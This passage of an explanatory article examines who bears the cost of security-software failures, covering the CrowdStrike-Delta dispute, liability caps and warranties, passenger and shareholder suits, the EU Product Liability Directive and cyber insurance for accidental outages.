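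CrowdStrike relies mainly on its contract with Delta and on Georgia's economic loss rule to limit what it owes. The contract limits each side's liability and excludes indirect and consequential losses. In Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), CrowdStrike's lawyer put its liability at less than $10 million. He again predicted a figure in the single-digit millions after the 2025 ruling, though the ruling doesn't confirm it. Under the economic loss rule, a company that has suffered only financial harm must normally rely on its contract, and the judge wasn't persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the rule.

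CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta made its own loss worse by relying on old IT systems and refusing their help. Most airlines had their systems running again within hours and were back to normal in a few days. United Airlines cancelled about 1,500 flights. The US Department of Transportation closed its investigation of Delta in 2026, but the investigation covered refunds and care for passengers, so its closure doesn't show that Delta recovered as fast as it could.

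A rough calculation shows how much each answer is worth. If Delta should have cancelled only as many flights as United, and its losses rose in proportion to cancellations, the outage itself would account for 1,500/7,000 of $500 million, or about $107 million. The dispute over recovery would then be worth nearly $400 million. But if the contractual limit holds, Delta gets less than $10 million whoever is right about its recovery. (The two airlines have different networks and systems, so the comparison is crude.)

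### What a cap leaves

Business software contracts usually exclude the vendor's liability for certain kinds of loss, often including lost profit, and cap its total liability, commonly at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

As an illustration, suppose the clerk's company pays its vendor $400,000 a year and loses $12 million, of which $9 million is lost profit and $3 million is spending on emergency staff and repairs.

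| What the contract or court allows | Most the company can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full compensation | $12 million | 100% |
| Lost profit excluded, no cap | $3 million | 25% |
| Lost profit excluded, cap of one year's fees | $400,000 | 3% |
| Lost profit excluded, cap of three years' fees | $1.2 million | 10% |
| Gross negligence removes both limits, but a third of the loss came from the company's slow recovery | $8 million | 67% |

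Tripling the cap takes a lot of negotiation and still leaves the company with 90% of the loss. A customer with a large loss will usually allege gross negligence because of the possible recovery shown in the last row. Even a one-in-five chance of recovering $8 million is worth $1.6 million before legal costs, or four times the basic cap.

The exception for gross negligence can come from the contract or from the law. Georgia law defines gross negligence as failure to take even the care that an inattentive person of common sense would take, and its courts generally won't let a contract excuse it. English law has no settled definition, so the company in Leeds would want its contract to define the term. The contract could specify, for example, that sending an untested detection rule to every customer at once removes the cap.

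A warranty, the vendor's promise about how a product will perform, often gives buyers less than they expect. The usual remedy is for the vendor to fix the fault or refund the unused part of the subscription. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report filed in March 2026, CrowdStrike says it typically promises that its cloud services will perform in line with general industry standards and, in material respects, as its online documentation describes. A lockout caused by a detector working within its documented error rate might not break that promise.

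The same note describes a further warranty that covers some of a customer's costs after a security breach. It applies to customers of Falcon Complete, a service in which CrowdStrike responds to attacks on the customer's behalf. The warranty probably wouldn't pay a customer whom the service locked out by mistake, because no intruder would have breached the customer's systems. The customer would then bear the cost of the false positive, although an automated response product can raise false positives as well as miss attacks. CrowdStrike reported no material costs from its warranties and indemnities as of January 2026, eighteen months after the outage.

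Buyers also need to check how a contract classifies an automatic lockout. CrowdStrike's terms for UK public-sector buyers (2024) treat incident response as a professional service, separate from product-related services. If a contract gives the two categories different warranties or liability caps, the amount a buyer can recover may depend on whether software or an analyst disabled the accounts.

### The gap in the middle

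A managed service provider can owe its clients more than it can recover from its vendor. Suppose it has 50 clients, each paying $100,000 a year, and pays a vendor $1 million a year for the detector. Each contract caps liability at one year's fees. If the detector fails for one client, the provider owes at most $100,000 and could recover all of it from the vendor. But a shared fault, which is also the reason lockouts need a cap, could make the detector fail for all 50 clients at once. The provider could then owe $5 million and recover only $1 million, leaving it $4 million short.

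The provider may argue that it owes its clients nothing because it followed the playbook they approved. The clients may have no contract with the vendor, so they can't simply claim from the vendor instead.

Faults that hit many customers at once are also the best argument for liability caps. A vendor can't easily set aside enough money to compensate thousands of customers for the same outage, and if it goes bankrupt, nobody gets paid. CrowdStrike's expenses from the outage, after insurance, were about $178 million over two financial years, roughly a third of what Delta alone says it lost.

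The argument against liability caps is that a vendor has less reason to prevent damage if it bears only a small part of it. CrowdStrike did suffer in other ways, as its shares fell 32% in eleven days, but by March 2025 its chief executive was telling analysts about a "comeback story". Staged release costs a vendor very little compared with the harm it can prevent, and customers can't do it for the vendor. It would therefore make sense to set a higher cap for harm from an update that the vendor released to everyone at once, and to leave the customer to pay for delays in its own recovery, which the vendor can't rehearse for it.

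### Passengers and shareholders

The passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so its liability cap didn't limit their claims. They sued in federal court for negligence and public nuisance to recover costs such as new flights and Uber rides. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) dismissed the case in June 2025. According to a CrowdStrike press release (2025), the court ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act blocks state-law claims related to airline services, even when passengers sue a supplier instead of the airline.

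The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons. The passengers then asked all the court's judges to reconsider the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

The 1978 law behind the ruling concerns air travel, so it wouldn't stop a claim against CrowdStrike by a hospital patient or a bank customer, though they would face other obstacles. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* therefore overstated the ruling when it concluded that CrowdStrike was effectively shielded from suits by its customers' customers. The ruling also hasn't ended the passengers' separate case against Delta. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reported that a federal judge let some of their claims proceed in January 2026.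 Delta is therefore defending claims over the outage while it tries to recover its own losses from CrowdStrike.

The shareholders alleged that CrowdStrike misled them about its testing. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reported that the judge found two questionable statements, about compliance with federal security requirements, but not enough to suggest that anyone intended to defraud investors. The shareholders didn't amend their complaint or appeal, so the judgment is final. It shows very little about how well CrowdStrike tested, since a company can test badly without committing fraud.

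### What changes in EU product liability

People without a contract will have a stronger claim in the European Union under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product, even if they were not careless. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI and software used over the internet. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones.

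Several of its rules fit security software well. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduces through a later update. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume the product was defective if it refuses. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or cap its liability to an injured person, so a cap of one year's fees would be no defence against a claim by a patient harmed when security software wrongly shut down a hospital system.

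But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It covers financial loss only when it results from one of these kinds of damage, as when an injured person can't earn a living.

The clerk's company therefore couldn't use the directive to recover its $12 million, nor could an employee use it to recover a bank charge caused by late wages. If Delta's case had arisen in Europe under these rules, the airline would still have depended on its contract and on national negligence law. Some passengers might have done better, because those in the Texas case say they suffered physical injuries while stranded, which the directive covers. They would still have to prove that defective software caused the injuries.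 A company can benefit indirectly, because an insurer that has compensated an injured person may be able to take over that person's claim.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there must apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. The clerk in Leeds can't rely on the directive, because the UK has its own product liability law.

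### Insurance when nobody attacked

Cyber insurance often pays for lost income when a company's systems stop working, but some policies pay only if an attack caused the failure. Others add "system failure" cover for accidental outages. Cover for failures at a supplier may be in a separate section with a lower limit.

United Airlines had cyber insurance that covered losses from the CrowdStrike outage. ch-aviation reports that the insurance covered up to $200 million of losses above the first $50 million, which the airline bore itself. United says that Homesite was the only one of its eight insurers that refused to pay, and it sued Homesite for $5 million in July 2026.

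Homesite's policy pays up to $5 million once losses pass $95 million. United puts its covered losses at $113.6 million, including $20.4 million for passengers' meals, hotels and travel credits. Homesite argues that United chose to make those payments, while United says the government required them. Without them, the total would be $93.2 million and Homesite would owe nothing, assuming the total and the $95 million threshold treat United's own $50 million share the same way. Homesite also disputes how United counted money recovered from others and how it estimated lost revenue on flights that ran as scheduled.

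A mass lockout by a company's own security software could be harder to claim on insurance than the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's software plainly failed, whereas an insurer could argue that software which disabled 2,000 flagged accounts did what the company had told it to do. The bank that tried to avoid reporting its lockout by saying it was not "unplanned" would have to argue the opposite to its insurer. A company that lets software act without approval should ask for policy wording that expressly covers mistaken containment actions.

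The company should also check its policy's waiting period for lost income, which is often eight hours or more. Suppose a lockout costs $100,000 an hour. If it lasts six hours, a policy with an eight-hour wait pays nothing. If it lasts twenty hours and the policy covers only the time after the wait, the company can claim for twelve hours, or $1.2 million, before subtracting its own share of the loss. Good rollback therefore reduces the total loss, but it may end the lockout before cover begins, leaving the company to bear the whole remaining loss.

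Good records make any of these claims easier to prove, though D3 Security declines to promise that they will lower a buyer's premium. Even a company with suitable cover may wait years for the money. A computer failure disrupted Southwest Airlines' flights for three days in July 2016, and one of its insurers refused to pay. A federal court ruled in the airline's favour in January 2026, nine and a half years later, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win in Southwest Airlines Coverage* (2026). Patti's *Court Backs Southwest's Interpretation Of Loss In Outage Suit* (2026) reports that $10 million of cover was at stake and that the court had to decide what "but for" meant in the policy.
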